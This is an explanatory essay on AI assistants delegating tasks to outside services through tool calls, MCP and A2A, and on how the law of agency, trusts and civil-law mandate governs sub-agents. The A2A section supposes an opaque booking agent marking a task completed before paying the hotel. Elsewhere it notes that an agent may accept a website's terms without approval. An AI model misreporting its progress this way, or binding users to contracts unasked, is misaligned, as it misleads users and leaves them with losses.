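# Duties an AI assistant owes its user when delegating to outside services

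## How an assistant hands a task to an outside service

An AI assistant is software that takes a user's request in ordinary language and acts on it, for example by searching for flights, comparing them and buying one. It can rarely do all of that alone. The airline holds the seats, so the assistant passes part of the task to an outside service, which is a tool, website, program or AI agent that another company runs. Brokers and solicitors were passing parts of their clients' business to other people long before computers existed. The law of agency (the rules on acting for somebody else) sets out when they may do so, how carefully they must choose the helper, what they must reveal and who pays if the helper fails. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules apply to AI software or the companies that offer it, but those rules are still the natural place to start because the arrangement looks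 much the same to the user.

### Tool calls

A language model, the kind of AI system inside an assistant, produces mostly text and cannot open a booking site or charge a card itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, describes this exchange in five steps. First, the developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and provides its inputs. The application then runs the tool and, in the fourth step, sends the output back to the model. Finally, the model either answers the user or makes another tool call, repeating the process as many times as the task requires.

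For a user who wants to fly to Chicago on Tuesday, the list of tools might include one for searching flights and another for buying tickets. The model fills in the city and date, and the application runs the search and returns a set of fares. The model then picks a fare and calls the second tool to buy the ticket. The user may have typed only one sentence before the money is spent.

The application executes every call, so whoever controls it can log a call, block it or ask the user about it before anything is sent. The developer can also force the model to call a particular tool, or limit it to a few. By default, the model decides whether to call a tool and which one, based on little more than each tool's description, which gives its name, a few sentences on what it does and when to use it, and the inputs it takes. OpenAI places these descriptions in the system message, the standing instructions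 that come before the conversation. Its guide suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn because accuracy is higher with a small number, so a model choosing a hotel service may be limited to a shortlist that someone else made.

### Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

A developer who writes an assistant's tools also writes their descriptions, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets outside companies supply both. MCP is a shared format, so a hotel company can describe its tools once and any assistant that follows the format can use them. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. The latest version came out on July 28, 2026. The Model Context Protocol overview calls the assistant's application the host, a connector inside it the client, and the outside service the server.

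The client first requests a list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and required inputs. After the model selects a tool, the client sends the call and passes the result back to the model. The server can also reply that it needs more information before it can finish, and it can change its list of tools.

So the outside service writes the text on which the model's choice depends, and also gains if the model chooses it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these exchanges, partly addresses this. Clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on how it behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Applications should show users the inputs before sending them, and a human should always be able to refuse a call.

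The overview seems stricter because it says hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before they use any tool or expose the user's data to a server. But the specification treats "must" as a formal requirement only when it is in all capitals, and these consent principles use lower case. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce them at the protocol level, so the connection still works if a company leaves out the confirmation box.

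MCP suits services with fixed inputs and fairly predictable outputs. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is for handing work to another AI agent that makes its own plan and may ask questions. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that coordinates with separate agents for flights, hotels and activities. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists four things the protocol standardises: the agent card, a file that states who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it; the task, a unit of work with an identifier and a current state; messages, which carry instructions and data; and artifacts, which are whatever the task produces. The assistant reads the card, sends a message and follows the task until it is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task may pause for more input or a login.

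Under A2A, the other agent is opaque to the assistant. The assistant sees the agent's card and the task's identifier and changing state, but not the agent's tools, model, memory or plan. The other agent may well call further services without the assistant knowing. The task's state is only what the other agent reports, so a booking agent could mark a task as completed before it had paid any hotel.

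Both protocols now sit in the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, and both specify how programs connect. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that the existing protocols create no duty of loyalty to the user, set no consent framework and place no limit on the commercial use of the data that passes through. This is a little harsh on consent, since MCP's overview includes principles on it, but nothing enforces them, so the practical difference is small. They worry more that defaults will become entrenched and companies will end up doing whatever the standards permit.

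### Principals, agents and what agents owe

The software industry calls a program an "agent" if it can plan and act with some independence. In law, the word has a narrower meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the standard summary of US agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, either of which can be a company. The principal shows agreement that the agent will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so. DeMott and Tan (2025), who cover English as well as US law, also include the agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations. For example, if a traveller authorises someone to book a hotel room and that person books it, the traveller owes the hotel the money.

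An agent is always a fiduciary, meaning someone who legally owes another person a duty of loyalty because that person has entrusted their affairs to them. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* connects this status to the serious consequences that an agent's acts can have for the principal. If a contract sets one party up to take legal steps on the other's behalf and under the other's control, a clause denying any agency has no effect. The parties can still narrow the relationship. For example, an auction house is the agent of the person who consigns a painting for sale, but the usual contract lets the house consult outside experts even if the owner objects.

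Agents owe several duties, and two of them carry most of the weight in delegation.

The duty of care requires an agent to use the skill and diligence that a reasonable person in the same position would use. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong measures this by the local standard for the kind of work involved, and an agent with more skill than that standard requires must use it.

The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the role. For example, under the American Law Institute's text, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, or use the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or anyone else's. The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the duty, but the consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed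 the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment.

An agent can keep the duty of care while breaking the duty of loyalty, for example by finding a client a good hotel but secretly taking a commission. An agent who books a hotel that closed last year, with nothing to gain from it, has broken only the duty of care.

The agent also has to follow the principal's lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal gave. The agent therefore needs authority to appoint a sub-agent, a person who does work that the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The sub-agent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, and the appointing agent must answer to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

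### The parties and their contracts

An ordinary delegated purchase involves at least four parties, and often five. The user makes the request, the provider offers the assistant to the user, and the model developer trained the underlying model. The provider and the developer may be the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, but Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, find that companies offering AI agents largely get their models from other companies. The remaining parties are the outside service and the final seller, such as a hotel.

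These parties do not all have contracts with each other. That matters because one party usually needs a direct contractual link, called privity, to sue another on a contract.

| Parties | Is there usually a contract? |
|---|---|
| User and provider | Yes, on the provider's terms of use |
| User and model developer | No, unless the developer is also the provider |
| Provider and model developer | Yes, where they are separate companies |
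| Provider and outside service | Often, if the provider lists the service as an app; often not, if the assistant merely visits a website |
| User and outside service | Usually, on the service's own terms, once the user buys something or opens an account |
| Outside service and final seller | Usually |
| User and final seller | Yes, if the service books in the user's name; perhaps not, if it buys the room and resells it |

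OpenAI's terms for app developers, for example, are a contract between the company and anyone who builds an app for its services, including an app that connects through an MCP server. Under its terms for business customers, any third-party product is subject to that third party's additional terms.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that users use apps at their own risk and should not enable an app unless they know and trust the application behind it and have read its terms. By enabling an app, the user authorises and instructs OpenAI to send it the relevant data, and OpenAI accepts no responsibility for that data once another company has it. Users are also responsible for transactions that OpenAI's agentic features make on their behalf. A lawyer would expect to find "authorise", "instruct" and "on your behalf" in an agency agreement, but the *Service terms* leave most of the risk with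 the user.

The user may not see every contract the assistant agrees to. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an AI agent with enough autonomy may accept a website's terms and conditions as a routine step, without asking for approval.

### A work trip for under $1,200

A user asks an assistant to arrange a work trip for less than $1,200. The assistant books a flight for $410. It then hands the hotel booking to another company's AI booking agent, which charges $640 for a room. The trip now costs $1,050, which is within the budget.

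An equivalent room was on sale for $560. The provider earns a $50 commission on the booking.

The booking agent receives the user's passport details. The company that runs the agent then becomes insolvent without paying the hotel. A new room costs $700. Unless someone covers the loss, the user has spent $1,750 on a trip that was meant to cost less than $1,200.

Did a request for a trip within a budget allow the assistant to bring in another company, or should it have asked the user first? If it could go ahead, what should the assistant or its provider have found out about a booking company before trusting it with $640? The price was within the budget but $80 higher than necessary, and it is not obvious whether staying within the budget is enough, or how far the $50 commission changes the answer. Did the booking agent need the passport details, and who was supposed to limit what it did with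 them? Someone could have checked with the hotel that the money had arrived, but it is unclear whose job that was. When the booking company cannot pay, does the $700 fall on the user or on the provider whose assistant chose the company?

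## Common-law rules on passing an agent's task to someone else

Under the largely judge-made common law of England, the United States and many other countries, an agent who has agreed to act for a principal may not pass the job to somebody else unless the principal has allowed it. Lawyers still quote the rule in Latin, *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that a delegate may not delegate. Its exceptions cover much of everyday business, so the leading cases are mostly about who has to pay when a helper causes a loss.

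### Why an agent may not delegate

The rule exists because the principal chose this particular agent. *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, a chapter of an old American treatise on contracts, describes the trust as personal, since it may rest on what the principal knows of the agent's ability and believes about the agent's integrity. The chapter also argues that if being an agent were enough to let someone appoint a replacement, the replacement could appoint another, and the principal could end up with a representative they had never heard of.

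The prohibition is narrower than the Latin suggests. Nwaenyo, a Nigerian lawyer, quotes Lord Justice Thesiger's 1878 explanation that the maxim prevents an agent from making a third person an agent of the principal. A solicitor who sends a clerk to deliver a letter does not make the clerk the client's agent. Willis, writing about administrative law in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, treats the maxim as "at most a rule of construction", meaning a presumption about what the person who granted a power intended.

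Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to do it. A principal who never mentioned helpers may therefore still have authorised the agent to use one.

### The exceptions

California turned the rule into a statute in 1872. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code (2005), which the current code repeats word for word, lets an agent delegate in four cases "and in no others":

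- the act is purely mechanical;
- the agent cannot do the act, and the sub-agent lawfully can;
- it is the usage of the place to delegate such powers;
- the principal has specially authorised the delegation.

None of these helps an agent whose principal has specially forbidden delegation.

Consent is the simplest exception, and outside California it need not be explicit. legalguide.ie's *Liability and Delegation*, an Irish summary that draws on English textbooks, explains that a contract may be made on the understanding that other people will do some of the work. A principal who knows about a helper and lets the work continue may also lose the right to object, at least until they give reasonable notice.

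Trade usage works similarly. Someone who sends goods to a distant market has probably accepted its customs, including the use of local brokers.

Lawyers use "necessity" for two different situations. In one, the agent was never able to do the act, perhaps for lack of legal or technical capacity, so the principal must have expected someone else to do it. In the other, something unexpected happens and there is no time to ask the principal. Nwaenyo gives the example of an agent in Lagos who has to carry out a contract in another Nigerian state but cannot get there because of the 2020 travel bans. California's list has no separate exception for emergencies, so an agent there would have to argue that the emergency made the act one the agent could not do.

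Mechanical acts are exempt because it makes no difference who performs them. In a 2002 judgment that Nwaenyo quotes, Nigeria's Court of Appeal confined the maxim to authority that involves trust or discretion. Filing a completed form is mechanical and choosing a hotel takes discretion, but many tasks fall in between. Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, called the way lawyers had drawn the same line for trustees a labelling game, because even menial tasks involve some discretion. The criticism is fair, since even a person who books a named room on a named date has to decide what to do if the price has gone up.

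Permission to delegate does not by itself release the agent from responsibility. Under the California Probate Code's *Section 4205* (2022), people who hold a power of attorney may delegate mechanical acts and later withdraw the delegation, but they remain responsible to the principal for how the other person uses or fails to use the authority.

### A professional who lacks the skill

The exception for acts that an agent cannot do may not protect an agent who takes on work beyond their ability. An architect who made a similar argument lost in the English case *Moresk Cleaners v Hicks* (1966). According to isurv's *Moresk Cleaners Ltd v Hicks*, a summary for surveyors, a laundry business hired architects to design an extension. The architects passed the design to a third party, and it turned out to be defective.

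The architects claimed an implied right to delegate specialised design work to a qualified subcontractor. Alternatively, they claimed implied authority to hire the designer on the laundry's behalf, which would have made the designer the laundry's agent and relieved the architects of responsibility for the design. The court rejected both arguments. An owner who entrusts a design to an architect is entitled to expect a proper design from that architect, and the architects should have asked permission before getting someone else to do their work.

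The court also set out what a professional can do when a job is too specialised. The professional can tell the client so, and either turn the job down or ask the client to employ a specialist directly. Alternatively, the professional can hire a specialist and stay liable to the client for the result. That liability is less harsh because the specialist then owes the professional the same duty that the professional owes the client. If the advice is wrong, the client can recover from the professional, who can recover from the specialist.

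California might not decide the case differently. The test in its statute is whether the sub-agent can "lawfully" perform an act that the agent cannot, which fits a missing licence better than a missing skill. Under the court's options, the client also knows either that the professional is unqualified or that the professional will be responsible for the work, and the architects wanted to avoid both outcomes.

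### Who answers to whom

Suppose a human travel agent hands a $640 hotel booking to a separate booking company, and the company books the wrong dates. The traveller's remedies depend on how the company became involved.

If the travel agent had no authority to use the company, section 2350 of the California Civil Code makes the travel agent the company's principal, and the traveller "has no connection with" the company. The traveller cannot sue the company as a sub-agent and is not bound by what it arranged. According to legalguide.ie, the traveller can ratify the booking, meaning accept it afterwards. Otherwise, the traveller's claim is against the travel agent.

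In the US, however, under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third), the American Law Institute's current text, either actual or apparent authority is enough for an agent to appoint a sub-agent. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The traveller could therefore end up with a valid sub-agent they never meant to allow, though the travel agent would still have breached their duty by exceeding their actual authority.

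Now suppose the traveller did authorise the travel agent to use a booking company, but not to set up a contract between the company and the traveller. The company is then an ordinary sub-agent. It can commit the traveller to pay the hotel, but according to legalguide.ie, a power to bind the principal does not create a contract between the sub-agent and the principal. There are two contracts in a chain, so the traveller claims from the travel agent, who claims from the company. The company must claim its fee from the travel agent.

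Under section 3.15, the travel agent remains responsible for what the company does, as was true under section 406 of the American Law Institute's earlier Restatement (Second). Unless the parties agreed otherwise, section 406 made the agent responsible for a sub-agent's handling of the principal's affairs as if the agent had done the work. *Agency*, the Institute's catalogue entry for the series, describes the earlier Restatement as completely superseded, but that Restatement remains useful because it covered sub-agents and other helpers in separate sections.

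The law is less settled on whether the sub-agent also owes the traveller anything. Since section 3.15 makes the sub-agent the principal's agent too, the ordinary duties follow even without a contract. California's code is less clear. Under section 2351, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal "in like manner with the original agent", yet under section 2022 a "mere agent of an agent" is not responsible as such to the principal. The two provisions are consistent if a "mere" agent of an agent is one who was not lawfully appointed, but the code does not define the phrase. Section 2351 also frees the original agent from responsibility for the sub-agent, but only towards "third persons", which includes the hotel but presumably not the traveller, who is the principal.

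The position changes again if the travel agent had authority to hire the booking company as the traveller's own agent. The company then answers directly to the traveller, and the travel agent's job was to make a sensible appointment. Under section 405 of the Restatement (Second), an agent was not liable for other agents who were not sub-agents, such as the booking company here, unless the agent had been careless in a duty to appoint or supervise them, had taken part in their misconduct, or had promised the service jointly with them.

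The travel agent pays for the company's negligence if the company is a sub-agent, however carefully they chose it, but pays only for their own fault if the company is the traveller's own agent.

### Privity between the principal and the sub-agent

Courts therefore work hard to decide whether a principal and a helper have privity. In two cases, English courts reached opposite conclusions.

Thesiger explained the maxim in *De Bussche v Alt*, which the Court of Appeal decided in March 1878. De Bussche, an English shipowner, wanted to sell a steamer, the *Columbine*, in Asia. In 1868 he consigned it to Gilman and Co., merchants in China and Japan, with a minimum price of $90,000. The letter of consignment was written on the assumption that Gilman, which had no office in Nagasaki, would appoint a good agent there, and it included a warning to choose with great care. With De Bussche's approval,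 Gilman gave the job to Alt, a merchant in Japan.

Alt had a buyer in mind, a Japanese prince who already owed him money. On February 24, 1869, his firm signed an agreement to sell the ship to the prince for $160,000, partly on credit and subject to confirmation by the prince's government. The court could find no definite arrangement for Alt to buy the ship himself until after March 18, so he had agreed to the resale before arranging his own purchase. He bought the ship at the minimum price, paying $90,000 to Gilman, who passed the money on. De Bussche did not learn that Alt planned to buy the ship until June, by which time the sale to the prince had gone through. De Bussche sued in 1873.

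Alt had several points in his favour. De Bussche had received the price he asked for, and cash buyers were hard to find. De Bussche had written to Gilman that he would accept part of the price on credit, but Alt said he never learned of this. The court accepted Alt's account, but it did not change the outcome. Alt had even suggested to Gilman that he might buy the ship himself, and Gilman had seemed open to the idea.

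The court still ordered Alt to hand over all his profit, the $70,000 difference between the two prices. It held that this was one of the special cases in which privity arises between a principal and a sub-agent, so Alt was liable as if De Bussche had employed him directly. Gilman's apparent willingness was no substitute for the consent of De Bussche, who owned the ship.

In *Accidia Foundation v Simon C Dickinson Ltd* (2010), reported by the Lloyd's Law Reporter, a foundation engaged an art dealer to sell a valuable drawing. The dealer asked a second dealer to find a buyer, and the second dealer took a commission without the foundation's consent.

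The principal fared much worse in the King's Bench Division case *Calico Printers' Association, Ltd. v. Barclays Bank, Ltd., and Anglo-Palestine Company, Ltd* (1930). Calico Printers had shipped goods to Beirut and asked Barclays to collect payment through a foreign bank that Calico Printers had named. It also asked Barclays to do its best to store the goods and insure them against fire. Barclays told the foreign bank to store and insure the goods if the buyers refused to pay. Nobody insured them, and they burned before the buyers had paid.

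The company sued both banks and lost against both at trial. According to the Court of Appeal report of *Calico Printers' Association, Ltd. v. Barclays Bank, Ltd* (1931), the trial judge found that the foreign bank had been negligent, either in failing to insure the goods or in failing to tell Barclays about the situation. But the company could not recover from the foreign bank because there was no privity between them. The company did have a contract with Barclays, but its claim was barred by a clause under which "no liability whatever" attached to the bank for the collection, storage or insurance.

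The company's choice of the foreign bank did not help its case. In a passage quoted in *Calico Printers Association v Barclays Bank Limited*, Mr Justice Wright explained that a principal does not make a contract with a sub-agent merely by expecting the sub-agent to do part of the work. The principal must also have authorised the agent to create that contract, which is "a very different matter requiring precise proof".

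The two decisions are not easy to reconcile, since both principals knew who the helper was and approved. De Bussche had gone a little further by writing to Alt's manager in Nagasaki on the assumption that Alt had taken on the job. It may also have mattered that Alt was keeping a profit, while the foreign bank had only been careless. Later English judges have quoted with approval a textbook's view that a sub-agent may be liable to the principal as a fiduciary even without a contract between them. A court could now reach the result in *De Bussche* on that basis, without relying on privity.

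Courts still use Wright's test, and a principal can invoke it against the middleman. In *Fairlight v Sotheby's*, which JD Supra summarises, Sotheby's sold a painting, decided that it was a counterfeit, refunded the buyer and asked the two co-owners for the money back. One of them, Fairlight, argued that the other had been its agent and Sotheby's only a sub-agent, so Sotheby's needed precise proof of a contract with Fairlight. The Court of Appeal held that there was no sub-agency and that, even if there had been, Sotheby's had the necessary proof. The agreement to return the money made little sense if it bound only one of the owners.

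### Suing the sub-agent for negligence

A principal without a contract may still have a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The main English authority is *Henderson v Merrett*, which the House of Lords decided in 1994.

The claimants were "Names" at the Lloyd's insurance market, individuals who backed insurance policies with unlimited personal liability. Each Name had a members' agent, who advised on which syndicates to join. A managing agent, often a separate firm, ran the syndicate and decided which risks to insure. Until 1990, when the two firms were separate, the Name had a contract only with the members' agent, who appointed the managing agent as a sub-agent. After enormous losses, many Names sued both kinds of firm, alleging that the managing agents had been negligent.

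Lord Goff held that the members' agents had to answer for any lack of care by the managing agents in underwriting, the work of accepting and pricing risks. The members' agents had argued that they could not have promised to underwrite, because Lloyd's rules barred them from doing it. Lord Goff admitted to being impressed by this argument but rejected it. The standard agreement appointed the members' agent to underwrite for the Name, and a firm can keep such a promise through somebody else. Otherwise no one would have been contractually responsible to these Names for the underwriting, which was the whole purpose of the agreements. The members' agents had promised reasonable care, whoever did the work, so a syndicate could lose money without anyone having broken that promise.

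The managing agents argued that the chain of contracts put a members' agent between themselves and the Names, and that a direct claim in negligence would defeat the point of that arrangement. Lord Goff saw no reason why a firm should not accept responsibility to two people for the same work. Someone who undertakes to use a special skill for another person, and knows that the person will rely on it, owes that person a duty of care. The managing agents owed the Names this duty even though the Names had lost only money and had no contract with them.

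The extra claim had practical value because the time limit for suing runs from the breach in contract but from the damage in negligence. A Name who was too late to sue in contract might still be in time to sue in negligence.

But sub-agents do not always owe such a duty. Lord Goff strongly suspected that the Lloyd's arrangement was very unusual and warned against inferring from it that other sub-agents would be directly liable. He compared it with an ordinary building project, where the owner hires a main contractor, who hires the subcontractors. The owner cannot normally sue a subcontractor for shoddy work that causes only financial loss, because the parties have chosen a structure in which claims pass along the chain. It is far from certain that Calico Printers would have won against the foreign bank under this approach.

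### Why a careful trustee can escape liability

Like an agent, a trustee, who holds and manages property for other people (the beneficiaries), is a fiduciary. But a trustee who delegates with care may not be liable to the beneficiaries if the delegate fails.

American trust law used to be at least as strict as agency law. Its 1959 restatement barred trustees from delegating anything they could reasonably be required to do personally, and from letting anyone else select investments. Trustees could take advice as long as they made the decision themselves. Langbein argued that this often produced a fiction in which the adviser "recommended", the trustee routinely agreed, and the trust paid for both. If the investment failed, the lawsuit was about whether the trustee had exercised independent judgment. He thought it more useful to ask whether the trustee had taken care in selecting, instructing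 and monitoring the adviser.

The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1995) enacts section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for US states. It lets a trustee delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the scope and terms of the work, and periodically reviewing what the agent does. A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's decisions or actions. California has different rules for agents and trustees. Agents may delegate only in four listed cases, while the California Probate Code's *Section 16052* (2023) lets trustees delegate investment and management functions whenever that is prudent.

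The United Kingdom reached much the same test from the opposite direction, by making its law stricter. According to the official notes to the *Trustee Act 2000* (2000), the earlier law was too easy on trustees, who were generally liable for an agent's default only if they had knowingly or recklessly broken their own duty. Under section 23, in *Part IV Agents, nominees and custodians*, a trustee is now liable if they failed to take proper care when making the arrangements or reviewing them. *Trustee Act 2000, Section 22* (2000) requires trustees to keep the arrangements under review for as long as the agent continues to act. The section 23 test also covers a substitute the agent appoints. According to the notes, trustees may let an agent appoint one only where this is reasonably necessary.

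The rules differ partly because the trust rule leaves someone else to sue. Under Section 9, the delegate owes the trust a duty of reasonable care. According to the official comment, the trustee is expected to enforce that duty and could not prudently sign a contract that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2000) goes further and makes the investment agent liable to each beneficiary. In Britain, the *Explanatory Notes Trustee Act 2000* (2000) refer to the duty of care that the agent owes the trustees under ordinary agency law. An agent's principal often has no comparable claim. If the law excused every careful agent, Barclays would hardly have needed its clause.

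An agent accepts a particular job, usually for a fee, and can turn it down or ask the principal for permission to bring in a specialist. Trustees, however, may be relatives with no financial training who have to look after a portfolio for decades, and traditionally they could not resign without a court's permission. Langbein sees no more reason to expect an ordinary person to be skilled at managing a portfolio than at stomach surgery. A strict rule would punish such trustees for getting help that the beneficiaries need. They may also have nobody suitable to ask for permission, since the person who set up the trust may be dead and the beneficiaries may be children.

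Under the trustee's rule, the beneficiaries bear the loss if a carefully chosen delegate is negligent and cannot pay. Some continental codes place a similar risk on the principals of ordinary agents who were allowed to appoint a substitute. At common law, a principal can still recover from an agent who used a sub-agent, unless the principal has given up that right by contract, as Calico Printers did.

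## Civil-law rules on passing a mandate to someone else

In France and Switzerland, an agent who has permission to delegate a task and chooses a suitable person for it is not usually liable for that person's mistakes, whereas a common-law agent who appoints a sub-agent usually is. German law also excuses careful agents, although German lawyers have argued for a century about whether this includes agents who charge a fee.

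These rules belong to the law of mandate, the contract by which one person agrees to manage another's affairs. Mandate is the nearest equivalent to agency in civil law, the family of code-based legal systems with roots in Roman law. The codes call the parties the mandator and the mandatary, roughly the principal and the agent.

### Paid and unpaid mandates

Illmer (2012), in *Systematik des Rechts der (entgeltlichen) Geschäftsbesorgung*, traces the mandate contract to classical Rome, where upper-class Romans gave medical treatment and legal advice without charging, at least officially. Humbler paid work fell under a separate contract of hire. Professionals came to expect fees anyway, and Roman law eventually let them sue for them while still classifying the mandate as unpaid.

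German scholars dropped this fiction in the nineteenth century. The first commission drafting the German Civil Code agreed with them and allowed a mandate to be paid or unpaid, but it offered no test for telling a paid mandate from an ordinary contract for services. The second commission returned to the Roman rule and made payment the test. Under section 662 of the code, a mandate is always unpaid, which is almost unique in Europe (Illmer's other example is Greece).

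Section 675 applies most of the mandate rules to paid contracts for managing somebody else's affairs, so a paid agent must, for example, report to the principal and hand over whatever the work brings in. Illmer points out that this did not solve the problem, because lawyers now have to distinguish these contracts from ordinary paid services. The list of rules in section 675 omits section 664, which deals with delegation.

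French mandate is narrower in a different way. A UNJF university course defines it as a contract that lets one person conclude a legal act in another's name. Booking a hotel room for a traveller fits that definition, but comparing hotels and sending the traveller a list probably does not. German law separates the mandate from the power to represent the principal, so a German mandate can cover both the booking and the comparison.

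### Substitutes and helpers

Suppose a travel agent has agreed to book a room and brings in a booking company. If the company is a substitute, it takes over the task, and the travel agent is liable only for fault in choosing it (*culpa in eligendo*), not for the mistakes of a well-chosen company. If the company is a helper, the travel agent keeps the task and uses the company to carry it out, so the company's fault counts as the travel agent's.

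Section 278 of the German Civil Code makes a person liable for the fault of helpers they use to perform an obligation. A teaching text from the Universität des Saarlandes compares this rule to a guarantee, because showing that you chose the helper carefully is no defence. An employer whose worker injures a stranger can use that kind of defence under section 831. The word "guarantee" slightly overstates the rule, since somebody must still be at fault. For example, section 278 does not make a travel agent pay if a flood closes the hotel.

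An independent business that an agent uses can be a helper rather than a substitute, as Koller (1985) points out in *Das Haftungsprivileg des Geschäftsbesorgers gem. §§664 Abs. 1 Satz2, 675 BGB*. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, distinguished the two in 1992 by what the agent owed. In a substitution, the agent may leave the performance itself to a third party and owes the principal only the provision of that third party. A helper is anyone, however independent, whom the agent uses to deliver what the agent still owes.

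Much depends on what the agent promised, and lawyers can disagree about that even for an everyday transaction such as a bank transfer. *Die Haftung der Erstbank für Verschulden der Zwischenbank bei der Giroüberweisung* (Koller and Faust, 1989) discusses transfers that pass through an intermediary bank. In a case decided in Düsseldorf in 1982, an intermediary forwarded an urgent transfer without the recipient's name or account number. The receiving bank put the money in a holding account and credited the recipient only after the year had ended, so the customer lost a tax advantage.

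Most German writers thought that the customer's own bank had promised only to pass the order on promptly, so it was not responsible for the intermediary's mistake. Köndgen disagreed, arguing that the intermediaries are the bank's helpers because the customer sees the transfer as a single service. Koller and Faust found the majority's arguments weak. They also pointed to a 1925 decision in which the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, had applied section 278 to a bank whose intermediary was late. The bank could choose between several routes, so its job did not end when it picked one. The court would have taken a different view if only one route had existed and the customer had expected, or should have expected, the bank to use it.

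The 1925 reasoning suits a travel agent rather well. An agent who could have booked through any of five companies seems to have promised a room, not just an introduction to whichever company they chose.

### Section 664 and agents who charge

Under section 664 of the German Civil Code, the agent may not, "in case of doubt", transfer performance of the mandate to a third party. If the principal has permitted the transfer, the agent is liable only for fault in making it. The agent is liable for the fault of helpers under section 278.

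The ban is only a presumption, so the parties can agree otherwise. An agent who ignores it is liable for all the loss the transfer causes. Section 665 also lets an agent depart from instructions if the principal would presumably approve. The agent must first tell the principal and wait for a decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. Koller applies this to delegation, so that in an emergency the agent can and must bring in outside help without asking.

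These rules plainly cover someone doing a favour, but it is less clear that they cover a paid professional, because section 675 does not mention section 664. The omission may mean that paid agents must answer for everyone they use, or it may be a gap for the courts to fill by analogy. The Reichsgericht applied section 664 to a paid agent in one decision, refused to do so in a later one, and then changed its position again. In 1952 its successor, the Federal Court of Justice, followed the earliest of these decisions but gave no reasons of its own. By 1985, according to Koller, most scholars accepted the analogy in principle, some only where the parties had a close relationship of personal trust. Others rejected it altogether.

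Lawyers disagree about which paid contracts section 675 covers. According to Illmer, some include every contract for services and then check whether each mandate provision fits. Others require independent work of an economic kind that looks after someone else's financial interests. A travel agent spending a client's money would probably qualify under either approach.

The obvious reason for excusing agents from liability for a substitute's mistakes is that the agents work for free. Koller gives the example of someone who promises to paint a room for free, falls ill and, with the owner's consent, sends a replacement. It would be harsh to make that person pay for the replacement's mistakes. But a master painter who charges for the job should be liable for a subcontractor's mistakes. If this were the only reason for the rule, paid agents could not rely on the rule.

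Koller thinks there is a second reason to excuse the agent from liability for a third party's mistakes, because liability would tempt the agent to misuse its discretion. A commission agent told to buy "at best" must decide when to buy and at what price, and the principal can hardly check afterwards whether another decision would have been better. Under section 670, the principal also reimburses the agent's necessary expenses, which can include the third party's fee. A liable agent's safest choice would be a wealthy firm, even an overpriced one, because the principal would pay the fee and the firm would have enough money to compensate the agent if sued. The agent might also avoid outside help that the principal needed.

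The argument works only if the principal pays for the third party. An agent who pays the third party themselves is tempted to hire the cheapest firm, and even more so if they are not liable for the results. Koller would therefore hold that agent fully liable under section 278. He would do the same where the agent had no real discretion. For example, a warehouse keeper is liable for the people who help store the goods, but might rely on section 664 when using someone else to pay customs duties for the owner.

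Koller's test differs from the Austrian one. He applies section 664 to agents who still owe the whole task but have used an outsider for all or part of it. An agent who promised only to find somebody has done the job once that person is hired, and needs no special protection. An independent booking company could therefore count as a helper under Austrian law and still fall under the lighter rule in Koller's reading of German law.

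Koller also used his theory to attack a standard term of the German banks. The term allowed a bank to bring in third parties whenever it thought this justified after also weighing the customer's interests, and it limited the bank's liability to the level in section 664. Koller objected to the word "also" because it let the bank weigh its own interests while leaving the customer with the risk that the third party became insolvent. He considered the term invalid, because an agent who chooses partly for their own advantage has lost the justification for the lighter liability rule.

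The agent's preference for a solvent third party is not always against the principal's interests. A traveller, for example, might be willing to pay a little more for a booking company that will still be in business on the day of the trip.

### France and Switzerland

Under the French rule, translated in French Business Law's *Article 1994 of the French Civil Code*, an agent answers for a substitute if the agent had no power to appoint one. An agent who had that power, but whose principal named nobody in particular, answers for the substitute only if the person chosen was "notoriously incapable or insolvent". The rule dates from the original code of 1804, as the text in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) confirms.

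Article 1994 does not ban an agent from appointing a substitute without permission, but an agent who does so is answerable for the substitute. If the principal named the substitute, the article does not make the agent answerable for them.

The word "notoriously" favours agents. A traveller whose booking company collapsed would apparently have to show that its financial troubles were common knowledge when the travel agent chose it, not just that a routine credit check would have revealed them. Article 1992, which French Business Law also translates, might help the traveller more. It makes agents liable for faults in their management, though less strictly if they are unpaid, and a careless choice could be such a fault.

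French law is stricter about mandates in which a person appoints someone to look after them if they later lose the ability to manage alone. Under Article 482 of the French Civil Code, the agent must act personally and may use a substitute only for specific acts of asset management.

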